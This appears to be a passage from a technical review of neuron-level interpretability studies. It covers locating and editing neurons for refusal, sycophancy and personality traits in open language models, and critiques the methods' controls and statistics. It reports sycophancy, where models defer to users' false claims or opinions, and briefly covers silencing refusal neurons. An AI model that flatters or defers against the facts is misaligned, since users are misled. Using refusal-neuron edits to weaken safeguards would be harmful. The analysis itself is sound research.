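Good additivity has been found only among the strongest neurons of one model, Qwen3-4B. Of the 105 possible pairs among its top 15 neurons, those in which at least one neuron had a clearly measurable effect had a mean violation of 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B, the violation averaged 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. On two other Qwen models, single neurons had effects too small to measure, so the ratios there (between 0.7 and 1.5) are mostly noise.

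The difference between layers makes sense because neurons in one layer all receive the same input, so silencing one can't change another's activation, while silencing an early neuron does affect the input to later ones. The additivity within a layer that Liu and colleagues call exact is exact only for the neurons' own outputs. Later layers can respond to two changes together differently from the sum of their responses to each alone, which may be why the figure for Llama within one layer isn't zero.

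A harder test is to predict the effect of silencing many neurons at once. The predicted drop along the trait direction is the sum of each neuron's coupling times its activation. For the 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, the predicted drop was 38.5 and the measured drop was 37.9. On Llama-3.2-3B, the measured drop exceeded the prediction by 11% for 50 neurons, 22% for 200 and 37% for 1,000. With 1,000 neurons silenced, about half of that model's answers became garbled. Silencing the ranked neurons still shifted the model in the expected direction, but later layers evidently added to the effect, and the sum becomes less reliable as more neurons are silenced.

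Neurons' effects on answers may not add up, even when their contributions to the gap do. In the sycophancy experiments on Qwen3.5-2B, silencing one neuron changed one answer and silencing another changed two, but silencing both changed five. An answer flips only when the gap crosses zero, and two shifts together can move it past zero when neither would alone. Anyone who tests neurons one at a time and discards those that seem to do nothing may therefore discard some that change answers in combination.

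### How much the list depends on the prompts and words

If perturbation probing finds real parts of the model, similar inputs should give similar lists of neurons. Liu and colleagues split their refusal prompts randomly into two halves, and 47 of the 50 neurons found with one half were also found with the other. Two random lists of 50 neurons from a model of this size would have fewer than 0.01 neurons in common on average.

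For sycophancy, a false statement may change both the facts in the prompt and the social pressure to agree. The paper therefore tries three kinds of contrast and reports that each shares 30 to 35 of its top 50 neurons with the original list. It concludes that the neurons respond to both factors and take part in checking facts under pressure. This seems reasonable, but the overlap table it cites lists contrasts for refusal, with overlaps of 31 to 36, so the sycophancy figures are hard to check.

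The choice of answer words matters more. In the refusal case, reducing one side from five words to two kept 78 to 86% of the neurons, and expanding the other side from one word to three kept 54%. Replacing the single refusal word with a different one kept only about 30%, or 15 neurons out of 50. Liu and colleagues consider this appropriate, because a new word defines a new direction and so a different behaviour. But people would call both behaviours refusal. If a sycophancy list is equally sensitive, replacing "No" with "Actually" might produce a list of mostly different neurons, even though the two corrections are equivalent to a user. The list would then reflect how the model starts a correction more than whether it makes one.

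### Two behaviours out of eight

Liu and colleagues applied the calculation to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B: refusal, sycophancy, choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, reasoning step by step, recognising a maths problem, calling a software tool and writing code. It produced a list of 50 neurons for each behaviour. Silencing the listed neurons affected refusal and sycophancy but had no effect on the other six behaviours. For refusal, it mostly changed the wording of refusals without making the model give harmful help.

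The researchers tried stronger interventions on some of the lists that had failed. Silencing 200 language neurons produced no Chinese in answers to English prompts, and silencing 200 fact neurons reduced the number of correct answers by at most one out of 16. Amplifying the maths neurons changed nothing. Any ranking has a top 50, so a neuron's place on the list isn't evidence that it has an effect. According to the researchers, the neurons on the six ineffective lists react strongly to the change of prompt but have very little coupling to the answer.

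They explain the split by the model's training history. In their view, learning to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training) leaves a model with a tendency to comply and agree, and later training on example answers and people's preferences counteracts it. When a small set of feed-forward neurons is responsible for counteracting the tendency, silencing them brings it back. The other six behaviours come from pre-training itself and depend mostly on attention, so no small set of neurons sustains them.

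This explanation came after the results, and it has only two positive cases to fit. Tool use is listed in the table of behaviours as having no opposition, but is described in the accompanying text as having opposition that runs through attention. The researchers also have a ratio meant to predict where silencing will work. It compares the last feed-forward layer's push along the direction with what was already in the residual stream. The ratio is 0.57 for refusal and for sycophancy and 0.20 for language, but the table has no value for the other five behaviours.

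When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after later training, every weight change above their threshold was in attention rather than in the neurons. They infer that the neurons already existed and that the model learned during training to route signals through them. But changes below a threshold can still matter. In the toxicity study, DPO left each output vector almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.99) while shifting activations throughout the network.

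### Does later training really oppose sycophancy?

The explanation holds for sycophancy only if models already agree too much after pre-training and later training reduces this. Recent measurements support the first condition more than the second.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a preceding claim such as "I think the answer is B". They used the probabilities to compute how far the model's own answer led the claimed one, and how much of that lead the claim removed. If the lead is 3 and the claim removes 2, the model keeps its answer. If later training raises the lead to 5 and the claim still removes 2, the model looks more resistant even though the claim has just as much influence.

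Straight after pre-training, every model deferred to false claims in the question, and a professor's claim already had more influence than an unreliable source's. Later training made the models stick to their answers more. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of test, so their account of the original habit holds up here. But counting changed answers can't show whether later training strengthened the models' preference for the right answer or added a tendency against agreeing.

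The result goes against the explanation when the user objects after the model has answered. In Yao and colleagues' study, the pre-trained models largely kept their answers when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every model with later training gave up its answers more often than its pre-trained version did, so later training created this kind of sycophancy.

Other kinds also get worse. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training on three tests:

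| Test | After pre-training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer after rebuttals | 59–78% | 43–68% |
| Agreeing with a user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 92–94% |
| Protecting a user's self-image when giving advice | 41–53% | 74–87% |

Only the first row fits the idea that later training opposes sycophancy. That row also seems to conflict with the results for bare objections, but the methods differed. Here, the rebuttals escalated to reasons and citations, and judge models graded free-form answers instead of reading probabilities. Most of the change came from training on example answers. The preference stage that followed raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

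In theory, preference training can increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic answers make up too large a share of the highly rewarded ones.

So the explanation could be right about correcting false statements and wrong about sycophancy in general. It could be tested on agreement with opinions, which later training strengthens rather than opposes. If opposition is what concentrates a behaviour in a few neurons, silencing any small group of neurons should have little effect on this agreement.

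### Can a short list explain a sycophancy direction?

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct computes a sycophancy direction and found that much more of the model was involved than fifty neurons. Their direction was the mean activation on prompts that told the model to be sycophantic minus the mean on prompts that told it not to be, taken at the last position of the prompt in layer 15. They then treated the model as a network of attention outputs and whole feed-forward outputs. An edge is the part of one component's input that comes from a particular earlier component.

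To test a set of edges, they kept only those edges at their values from the sycophantic run. All other edges took values from a corrupted run, in which the model's position along the direction was the one it has under the opposite instruction. Faithfulness is the share of the difference that the kept edges restore:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{kept edges only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

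Here $m$ is the position along the direction. If $m$ is 10 in the intact run, 2 in the corrupted run and 9 with only the kept edges, faithfulness is 7/8, or about 88%. The researchers required 85%.

The sycophancy direction passed with a connected set of 16,451 edges, 6.3% of the 260,956 available. A refusal direction needed only 699 edges, but with a different corruption. For a second sycophancy direction, averaged over the model's responses, the largest connected set tried had 14,656 edges and reached only 77%.

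These counts depend on the rules of the search. A connected set of 3,403 edges restored 82% for the prompt direction, so a slightly lower threshold would have given a circuit about five times smaller. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges restored all of it when they didn't have to form complete paths from the input. Many of the edges in the larger set may be there to connect the others.

An edge count can't be converted into a neuron count. A feed-forward node contains thousands of neurons, and its output can feed many later components, so 50 neurons could account for many edges. The choice of unit also affects circuit size. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, circuits for a grammar task in Llama-3.1-8B were about 100 times smaller when made of neuron activations than when made of the individual numbers in a feed-forward layer's output.

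That grammar task is also the best evidence that short lists can work. The model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness when all the others were held at their average values. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

Silencing neurons tests whether the model needs them, not whether they are enough to produce the trait. In another experiment on sycophancy circuits, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the two instructions directly and measured the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Removing 9,776 edges eliminated the whole preference, but keeping only those edges restored just 17% of it. Even keeping 99,979 edges restored only 77%. An 80% drop after silencing 50 neurons is therefore compatible with a computation that involves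 a large part of the model.

Choosing neurons by coupling alone works even worse. In the toxicity study, Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons whose output vectors aligned best with the toxicity direction and gave them their post-DPO activations. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Changing every neuron whose contribution had fallen, which was more than half of all neurons, came close to DPO's full effect or exceeded it. Perturbation probing should pick better neurons because it also uses activations, but nobody seems to have tested its sycophancy list for sufficiency, as was done for the grammar circuit.

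Part of the computation happens outside feed-forward neurons. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads that bring a user's opinion into the answer. Silencing these heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. When a user asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the model's original answer. A list of neurons might include units that act on the output of these heads, but not the heads themselves.

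The direction can also capture too little of the trait. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu replaced only the model's position along the response direction with its value under the non-sycophantic instruction, which removed about 30% of the preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that position removed 49%, and replacing the whole state removed 81%. Steering along the same direction still lowered judged sycophancy from 80 to 39 out of 100, and 2,998 edges carried nearly all of that effect. The direction is useful for changing the model's behaviour, but finding every neuron that writes it would leave most of the natural difference in sycophancy unexplained.

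## Can the two kinds be found by comparing text that shows a trait with text that shows its opposite?

Perturbation probing starts from a pair of words, such as "Yes" and "No", that stand for the two behaviours, but a broad trait such as extraversion has no such pair. A simpler approach is to have the model answer questions as an extravert and as an introvert, record its neurons' activations both times, and pick the neurons whose activations differ.

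Two studies do this for extraversion and the other Big Five personality traits. Deng, Tang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) introduced the method NPTI in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, tried to get the same control over the traits with far fewer neurons. Both methods infer a neuron's effect on a trait from when the neuron is active. They don't use the neurons' output vectors, so they don't compute a coupling or a contribution.

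### NPTI counts how often a gate opens

Deng and colleagues first built PersonalityBench, a set of about 36,000 items for each trait, each pairing a description of a person with a question about a situation. ChatGPT wrote both, starting from behaviours in a standard 300-item questionnaire (making friends easily, for example) and adding a dilemma so that different characters would answer differently. One question asks whether you would join a group fitness class or exercise alone at home. The model's answer favours the class when it is given the extraverted description, and staying at home, away from other people's opinions, when it is given the introverted one. Five students checked a sample of the questions, and for each trait a majority of them judged that at least 90% of the sampled questions could separate the two poles.

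While the model writes its answers, NPTI counts the tokens on which each neuron's gate is open, meaning that $\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)$ is above zero. The score is the difference between the two poles:

$$\delta_n = \Pr{}_n(\text{gate open} \mid \text{high trait}) - \Pr{}_n(\text{gate open} \mid \text{low trait})$$

If a neuron's gate is open on 60% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 45% of those in introverted answers, its $\delta_n$ is 15 percentage points. Neurons above 10 points go into a high set and those below −10 go into a low set. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, their main model, Zheng and colleagues counted an average of 21,223 neurons in the high set and 22,140 in the low set, together more than 9% of the model's neurons.

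To make the model more extraverted, NPTI raises the gate output $g$ of the neurons in the high set and closes the gates of those in the low set, at every token:

$$g' = \begin{cases} g + \gamma\, a_{95}\, f(\delta) & \text{in the high set} \\ \min(0, g) & \text{in the low set} \end{cases} \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta| - 0.15)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the edit, usually 1.4, and $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal values. The weight $f$ is 0.38 for a neuron that barely qualifies, 0.5 at 15 points and 0.82 at 30 points. At the usual strength, the edit adds 0.7 to a neuron at 15 points with an $a_{95}$ of 1. The two sets swap places when the aim is to make the model more introverted.

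However, the neuron still multiplies the gate output by the input value, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the edit raises a gate output from 0.5 to 1.2. The activation then goes from 1 to 2.4 if the input value is 2, and from −1 to −2.4 if it is −2. The edit therefore strengthens the neuron's existing effect on that token, whether the neuron was adding its output vector or subtracting it. Deng and colleagues describe the two sets as controlling the positive and negative aspects of a trait, but their selection rule does not use the sign of the activation.

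### How well NPTI changes the answers

A ChatGPT judge scored the edited models on about 90 new questions per trait. Each answer got up to 5 points for showing the intended pole. The reported score is the sum of the averages for the high and low poles, so the maximum is 10. An unedited model should get about 6, because a higher score at one pole means an equally lower score at the other. Zheng and colleagues later measured 5.99 for unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

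These are the results on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over the five traits:

| Method | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| Detailed description of the character in the prompt | 9.43 | 9.92 |
| One adjective in the prompt | 8.39 | 9.94 |
| Steering vector added at one layer | 8.20 | 8.87 |
| Shifting selected attention heads | 6.93 | 9.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.84 |

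NPTI tied with a well-written, detailed prompt. It did better on neuroticism (9.92 against 9.54) and worse on openness (8.50 against 9.21). Five human judges who ranked answers to 200 questions also gave the two similar average ranks, 2.27 for NPTI and 2.32 for the prompt, with fine-tuning at 2.37.

The method also worked on other models. Averaged over the traits, it scored 9.47 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 9.15 on Gemma-2-9b-it and 8.22 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The better of the two prompts scored 8.55, 8.86 and 7.98 on the same three models. On Mistral, prompting with a single adjective scored higher than NPTI on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

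An outside test of NPTI was less favourable. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interviewed the model with a 44-item personality questionnaire, and had a GPT model score the replies from 1 to 5. Across the strengths they tried, up to 2.0 in both directions, NPTI moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. Their own method, which adds weight changes learned in fine-tuning, moved it between 1.1 and 4.9. When they set all five traits at once, NPTI's correlation between the requested and measured levels averaged .43 and was slightly negative for neuroticism. Ordinary prompts reached .83, well above either method. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival technique, and they used a different model and different questions from the original study. Still, PersonalityBench's test questions resemble the questions used to pick the neurons, so NPTI's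 near-perfect scores there probably overstate its control elsewhere.

### DPN-LE measures the size of the difference

Zheng and colleagues published DPN-LE in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational-linguistics conference. They suspected that many of NPTI's neurons have little to do with personality and that changing them damages other abilities. Their method uses the first 1,000 PersonalityBench questions for each trait. The model reads each question once with a high-trait description and once with a low-trait one, each drawn at random from a pool of 80. DPN-LE then records every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. This is the full activation, with the sign that the input value gives it. The difference between the two averages is

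$$s_n = \bar{a}_n^{\,\text{high}} - \bar{a}_n^{\,\text{low}}$$

A raw difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the neuron varies anyway. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size in psychology, divides the difference by the typical spread within the two groups:

$$d_n = \frac{s_n}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{high}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{low}}^2}{2}}$$

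Suppose a neuron averages 1.2 on the high-trait prompts and 0.6 on the low-trait ones, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.36 + 0.64)/2}$, or about 0.71, so $d$ is $(1.2 - 0.6)/0.71$, or about 0.85. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect, and DPN-LE uses it as the cut-off on LLaMA.

A second filter keeps only the neurons whose raw difference is among the largest 0.5%. A neuron that averages 0.06 on one set and 0.02 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on both, has a $d$ of 2. But its raw difference is only 0.04, and restoring that difference would hardly change the model.

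Neurons that pass both filters go into a high set if $d$ is positive and a low set if it is negative. Zheng and colleagues call the sets mutually exclusive, which is true by definition because $d$ can't be both above 0.8 and below −0.8. This doesn't show that the neurons are specific to personality. Testing that would require other kinds of text.

The method edits layers 12 to 31 of LLaMA, where a plot of the activations starts to show separate clusters for the two poles. It selects about 72 neurons per layer, or some 1,400 in total, which is 0.5% of the neurons in those layers and about 97% fewer than NPTI changes. While the model writes, every selected neuron gets a fixed addition:

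$$a_n' = a_n + \gamma\, s_n$$

Adding $\gamma s_n$ moves both sets towards their high-trait values, since $s_n$ is positive in the high set and negative in the low set. Subtracting it moves them the other way. A variant, DPN-LE<sub>w</sub>, multiplies each addition by a weight between 0.75 and 1 that is larger for neurons with larger effect sizes.

In practice, the effect-size filter barely changes the selection. In layer 12 of LLaMA, an average of 29% of all neurons have an effect size above 0.8, from 21% for agreeableness to 41% for openness. Even for the traits with the noisiest selections, the filter discarded only 1 to 4% of the neurons that had passed the magnitude filter. DPN-LE in effect picks the neurons with the largest raw differences, which favours neurons with generally large activations. A neuron with a modest activation and a long output vector could matter more to the answer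 and still not be selected.

Zheng and colleagues lowered the cut-off for Cohen's d to 0.3 for Qwen, saying that its differences are generally weaker. Yet in the layer they report, 40% of Qwen's neurons exceed 0.8, more than in LLaMA. Raw differences might well be smaller in Qwen, but Cohen's d already adjusts for scale. The lower cut-off probably had little effect on the selection, because the magnitude filter largely determines which neurons are chosen.

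### Does the shorter list do less damage?

On LLaMA, DPN-LE's average trait score was 9.11, against the 9.43 that Deng and colleagues reported for NPTI. Fluency was lower too, at 9.08 against 9.86. On Qwen, DPN-LE scored 8.89 and beat both prompting methods, but Zheng and colleagues didn't include NPTI in that comparison. The earlier paper's 9.47 for NPTI on the same model suggests that NPTI would have won. (The two papers' scores for the prompting methods on Qwen differ by only about 0.1, so the comparison is reasonable.)

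The main argument for DPN-LE is that it preserves other abilities. Zheng and colleagues tested this on LLaMA only, with school maths problems (GSM8K), factual questions (TriviaQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). They picked the best strength separately for each trait and pole when they measured personality, with values from 0.8 to 1.5. For the ability tests they used 0.8 throughout. The trait scores that belong with the ability results are therefore lower than 9.11:

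| Method and strength | Trait score | Maths, high / low pole | Factual questions, high / low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, 1.4 | 9.43 | −16.0 / −40.8 | −5.1 / −6.5 |
| DPN-LE, 0.8 | 8.02 | −10.3 / −5.1 | −6.2 / −8.2 |
| DPN-LE<sub>w</sub>, 0.8 | 7.84 | −7.1 / −5.9 | −4.0 / −5.9 |

The ability columns show the average change in percentage points. DPN-LE's advantage is nearly all in maths. On factual questions, the unweighted version did more damage than NPTI, and on HotpotQA all the average changes in exact answers were under 2 points. Assuming an unedited model scores 6, DPN-LE at this strength also shifted personality only a little over half as much as NPTI. A fair comparison would require weakening NPTI until its trait score fell to about 8 and then testing the maths again.

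The large maths losses reported for NPTI are in doubt. In the original paper, the worst loss on the same test was 4.1 points, and the average was 1.0 for the high poles and 2.6 for the low poles. By those figures, NPTI harms maths less than DPN-LE does. The strength of the edit could explain part of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues used 1.4 for every trait, whereas the original tuning for openness covered only 0.4 to 0.9, and the rerun's largest loss (66 points) was for low openness. But the original tuning for extraversion included 1.4, and the loss for the introverted pole was 3.4 points in the original paper and 60.3 in the rerun. The unedited models had similar scores (77.9% and 75.4%), so the cause is more likely to be how each team applied the edit or prompted the model.

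Zheng and colleagues suggest that results are worse for the low poles because the model has to inhibit its usual way of writing, which needs more complex changes. On maths, however, their own method lowers scores more for the high poles, by an average of 10.3 points compared with 5.1 for the low ones. The effect also varies a good deal between traits. Making the model neurotic with DPN-LE lowered the maths score by 18.8 points, while making it disagreeable raised it by 1.1.

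DPN-LE also did poorly at imitating particular people. In the 2024 version of their paper, Deng and colleagues had models answer a 300-item questionnaire as each of 300 real individuals and measured how far the answers were from that person's own. Summed over the five traits, the average error was 3.50 for NPTI and 5.96 for a prompt with examples. Zheng and colleagues report 6.75 for DPN-LE. NPTI had an advantage because it could use each person's scores on a shorter questionnaire to set the edit, which DPN-LE didn't do.

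### What the number of neurons and the strength do

Zheng and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit and the share of neurons selected in each layer. These are averages over the five traits on LLaMA:

| Neurons selected | Strength | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 |
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
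| 0.5% | 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 8.63 | 8.13 |
| 3% | 1.0 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

At a strength of 1.0, increasing the share of selected neurons from 0.5% to 3% hardly raises the trait score and lowers fluency. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of highly specific neurons works better than a larger, less specific one. But selecting more neurons at the same strength also makes the edit bigger, and a bigger edit harms fluency even when the neurons stay the same. Comparing settings with similar fluency is more informative. At a fluency of about 8.15, the 0.5% set has a trait score of 8.85 and the 2% set has a score of 8.63. The smaller set's slight advantage is weak evidence that its neurons are special.

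Deng and colleagues saw the same trade-off with NPTI. Lowering the 10-point threshold selected more neurons, which raised the trait score for agreeableness and lowered fluency. Removing the weight $f$, so that borderline neurons were changed as much as the others, hardly affected the trait scores but made most answers less fluent. Much of what the borderline neurons do seems unrelated to personality.

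### From "more active" to "pushes the trait up"

Both methods assume that a neuron that is more active on high-trait text pushes the model towards the trait. How much the editing results support this is easiest to work out for DPN-LE. Because it adds the same amount to a neuron at every token, its edit to one layer is the same as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$\Delta x = \gamma \sum_{n} s_n\, w_{\text{out},n}$$

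The sum runs over the selected neurons in the layer. Along a trait direction $v$, this moves the model by

$$v \cdot \Delta x = \gamma \sum_{n} s_n\, c_n$$

where $c_n$ is the coupling. Leaving aside what later layers do with it, the edit strengthens the trait if the sum is positive, and single terms can still be negative. Take three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Difference $s_n$ | Set | Coupling $c_n$ | Push from the edit at $\gamma = 1$ |
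|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +2.0 | high | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| G | +1.5 | high | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| H | −1.0 | low | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Total | | | | +1.0 |

G is mislabelled, but a researcher might not notice because the edit works. G is more active on high-trait text, yet it pushes the trait down, and leaving it out would raise the total to 1.6. A neuron like G could suppress the trait and become more active when the trait is strong, as some suppression neurons do for single words.

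A neuron that the edit moves in the right direction can still be either a generator or a suppressor. In the earlier example, neurons B and C would both be in DPN-LE's low set, although B was a suppressor and C was a generator.

Another possibility is that a neuron responds to the trait but has almost no influence on it. Once an early part of the model represents the character as an introvert, everything that later reads from the residual stream can respond to that information, which may be why 29% of the neurons in one layer differ so strongly. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a related gap between detecting a trait and producing it, although they studied directions instead of neurons. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer as 406 fictional characters and fitted a direction to each Big Five trait. The directions cleanly separated adjectives typical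 of one pole from those typical of the other. Adding the directions to the model's state reliably changed which statements it picked from a list, but had limited influence on its free writing.

NPTI's results hint that a large activation difference does not reliably mean a strong effect on the trait. If it did, the layers with the most selected neurons would probably matter most. The neurons NPTI selects are concentrated in the deep layers, but when Deng and colleagues edited a few layers at a time, for agreeableness and neuroticism, the middle layers had the most effect.

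The contrast can also pick up things other than the trait. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) warns that trait directions built from questionnaires, descriptions or final response tokens might capture only the form in which a trait appears. The same concern applies to neurons. In one of DPN-LE's examples, the unedited model gives a balanced answer about a conflict with a colleague, while the disagreeable version opens with "Ugh, really?" A neuron that promotes sighs and slang would differ between the two poles, and raising its activation would satisfy a judge who reads for tone, but it might not make the model less cooperative.

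### The controls that are missing

The interventions do support the claim that the selected neurons, as a group, influence how the model writes. Moving thousands of them towards their high-trait state raised the answers' scores on the trait, and moving them the other way lowered the scores. This held for all five traits on LLaMA and mostly held on the other models tested.

Neither paper reports what happens when the researchers edit other neurons instead. This matters a lot for DPN-LE, because thousands of neurons per layer pass the effect-size filter and only about 72 are selected. Researchers could pick 72 at random from the others that pass and scale up the values added to them until the edit is as large as the original. If this changed the trait as much for the same loss of fluency, there would be no special reason to call the selected neurons personality neurons. Editing a second group,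 with effect sizes near zero, would show how much any edit of that size changes the judge's scores.

Both methods also change their two sets together. NPTI raises one set while closing the gates of the other, so raising the high set could account for the whole effect, and the results can't show whether the low set contributes anything. DPN-LE never silences a neuron. It adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which shows the effect of a shift but not what the neuron was contributing before. Closing the gates of NPTI's low set and changing nothing else would come closest to the silencing test that separates generators from suppressors.

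Zheng and colleagues could check the labels with data they already have. They recorded the activations, and the output vectors are in the public weights. With a trait direction, they could split the high set by the sign of the coupling and add $\gamma s_n$ to each half separately. If adding it to the half with negative coupling made the model less extraverted, activation differences alone would be putting those neurons in the wrong group.

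## What happens when each group is silenced or amplified?

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor $g$ changes its contribution from $C_n$ to $gC_n$. If nothing else in the model reacted, the push along the trait direction would change by

$$\Delta = (g - 1)\,C_n$$

Silencing means $g = 0$ and doubling means $g = 2$, so the two edits should have equal and opposite effects. This gives four predictions:

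| | Silence | Double |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | trait falls | trait rises |
| Suppressors | trait rises | trait falls |

The trait studies described so far can't be used to test all four, because they silenced one mixed list of neurons or changed both groups at once. The most complete test uses multiple-choice tasks, with answering correctly in place of a trait.

### How NeuronLLM picks its two groups

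Li and colleagues applied their method, NeuronLLM, to LLaMA 2-7B, LLaMA 2-13B and Baichuan 2-7B, all released in 2023. The four tasks were naming the type of a proper noun, splitting a sentence into phrases, judging the sentiment of a film review, and answering commonsense questions. Every question had four options, and the model replied with one letter. The researchers asked each question with its options in three shuffled orders and added up each neuron's scores.

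The name for their stepwise scoring method is integrated gradients. Let $F(a)$ be the probability of the correct letter, among the four letters only, when the neuron's activation is set to $a$, and let $F'$ be its slope. With $m$ steps between zero and the actual activation $a_n$, the score is

$$\text{IG}_n = \frac{a_n}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} F'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,a_n\right) \approx F(a_n) - F(0)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2, and the slopes of the correct letter's probability at activations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The average slope is 0.075. Multiplying it by the activation gives a score of 0.15, so silencing the neuron should lower the probability of the correct letter by about 15 percentage points. Using only the slope at the actual activation would give 0.10, because the curve has begun to flatten there. This example uses four steps, while Li and colleagues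 used 16.

The researchers scored the neurons on only five questions per task. For each question, they took the 5,000 highest and 5,000 lowest scores. They then discarded neurons with mixed roles, summed the remaining scores, and kept the top 100 neurons as "good" and the bottom 100 as "bad". Each group is about 0.03% of the neurons in the 7B models. Because neurons with mixed roles were discarded, the experiment shows what neurons with a consistent role do, but not how common they are.

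The score covers one neuron at a time, and only up to its actual activation, so it may not predict the effect of doubling that activation or of changing 100 neurons at once.

### All four predictions hold on average

The test used 100 new questions per task, again in three orders each. Half were questions that LLaMA 2-7B could answer and half were questions it couldn't, which left room for accuracy to move both ways. These are the average changes over the four tasks:

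| Model | Silence good | Double good | Silence bad | Double bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −42.1% | +14.3% | +10.8% | −44.6% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46.0% | +19.3% | +19.3% | −28.9% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −22.8% | +7.9% | +3.7% | −26.0% |

The percentages are relative to the original accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as −50%. Of the 48 results behind the table, 47 went in the predicted direction. The exception was splitting sentences into phrases on LLaMA 2-7B, where silencing the bad neurons didn't help. The +10.8% average apparently counts this failure as zero, so it is probably a little too high.

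As a control, which the personality studies lack, Li and colleagues also altered 100 randomly chosen neurons and, separately, 100 neurons with high activations. Neither change moved average accuracy by more than 0.8% in the intended direction on any model. The second control is more useful because it makes it unlikely that changing any 100 strongly active neurons would have had the same effect.

On both LLaMA models, doubling the bad neurons did slightly more damage than silencing the good ones. A method that looks only for neurons that support a behaviour would miss the bad neurons.

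The researchers then combined the edits, silencing good neurons and doubling bad ones to lower accuracy, and doing the reverse to raise it. They altered 100 neurons in total each time, tried mixtures from all good to all bad in steps of 10%, and reported the best. On LLaMA 2-7B, the best mixtures lowered accuracy by 51.4% and raised it by 16.7%. The changes were −54.2% and +22.8% on Baichuan, and −33.0% and +9.2% on LLaMA 2-13B.

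Li and colleagues treat the mixtures' advantage over either group alone as evidence that the two groups jointly determine performance. But the mixtures include the all-good and all-bad sets, so the best mixture will nearly always do at least as well as either group. In 8 of the 24 combinations of model, task and direction, the reported mixture scored the same as one of the groups. Li and colleagues also don't mention using separate questions to choose the mixture, so some of the advantage may be due to chance.

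On the naming task, Baichuan's accuracy fell by 34.0% when the researchers silenced good neurons and by 24.4% when they doubled bad ones. Combining the two edits lowered accuracy by 63.6%, more than the sum of the separate drops, even though it altered no more neurons than either edit alone.

Whether traits would behave the same way is an open question. One could run the procedure on sycophancy by treating the option that agrees with the user as the "correct" one. That would show how the neurons affect the model's choice between letters, but they may affect its full written answers differently.

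### The same neurons on different tasks

Li and colleagues report that the same neurons can help with one task and harm another. They removed the neurons that several tasks shared, then applied the accuracy-raising edit to the rest on LLaMA 2-7B:

| Neurons edited to improve | Sentiment | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (720 good, 480 bad) | +10.7% | −11.8% |
| Commonsense (100 good, 400 bad) | −18.3% | +10.7% |

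So an edit that improves one task can damage another by as much or more. This doesn't establish that any single neuron has opposite roles, because the researchers edited 1,200 neurons in the first case and 500 in the second, and some may have produced the benefit while others produced the harm. Testing for opposite roles would require finding neurons with a clearly positive score on one task and a clearly negative score on the other, and altering them one at a time.

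When the researchers altered 100 neurons that appeared on the lists for more than one task, all four tasks improved or got worse together. On Baichuan, the average changes were −53.0% and +18.9%, almost as large as with each task's own neurons. On LLaMA 2-13B, altering the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 14.5%, less than half the effect of altering each task's own neurons.

Li and colleagues interpret these neurons as supporting abilities that several language tasks require. But all four tasks used the same layout, with instructions, a worked example, four options and a one-letter reply, so the shared neurons may instead help the model handle that layout. A trait study that used only one format would have the same problem.

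### Does promotion work better than suppression?

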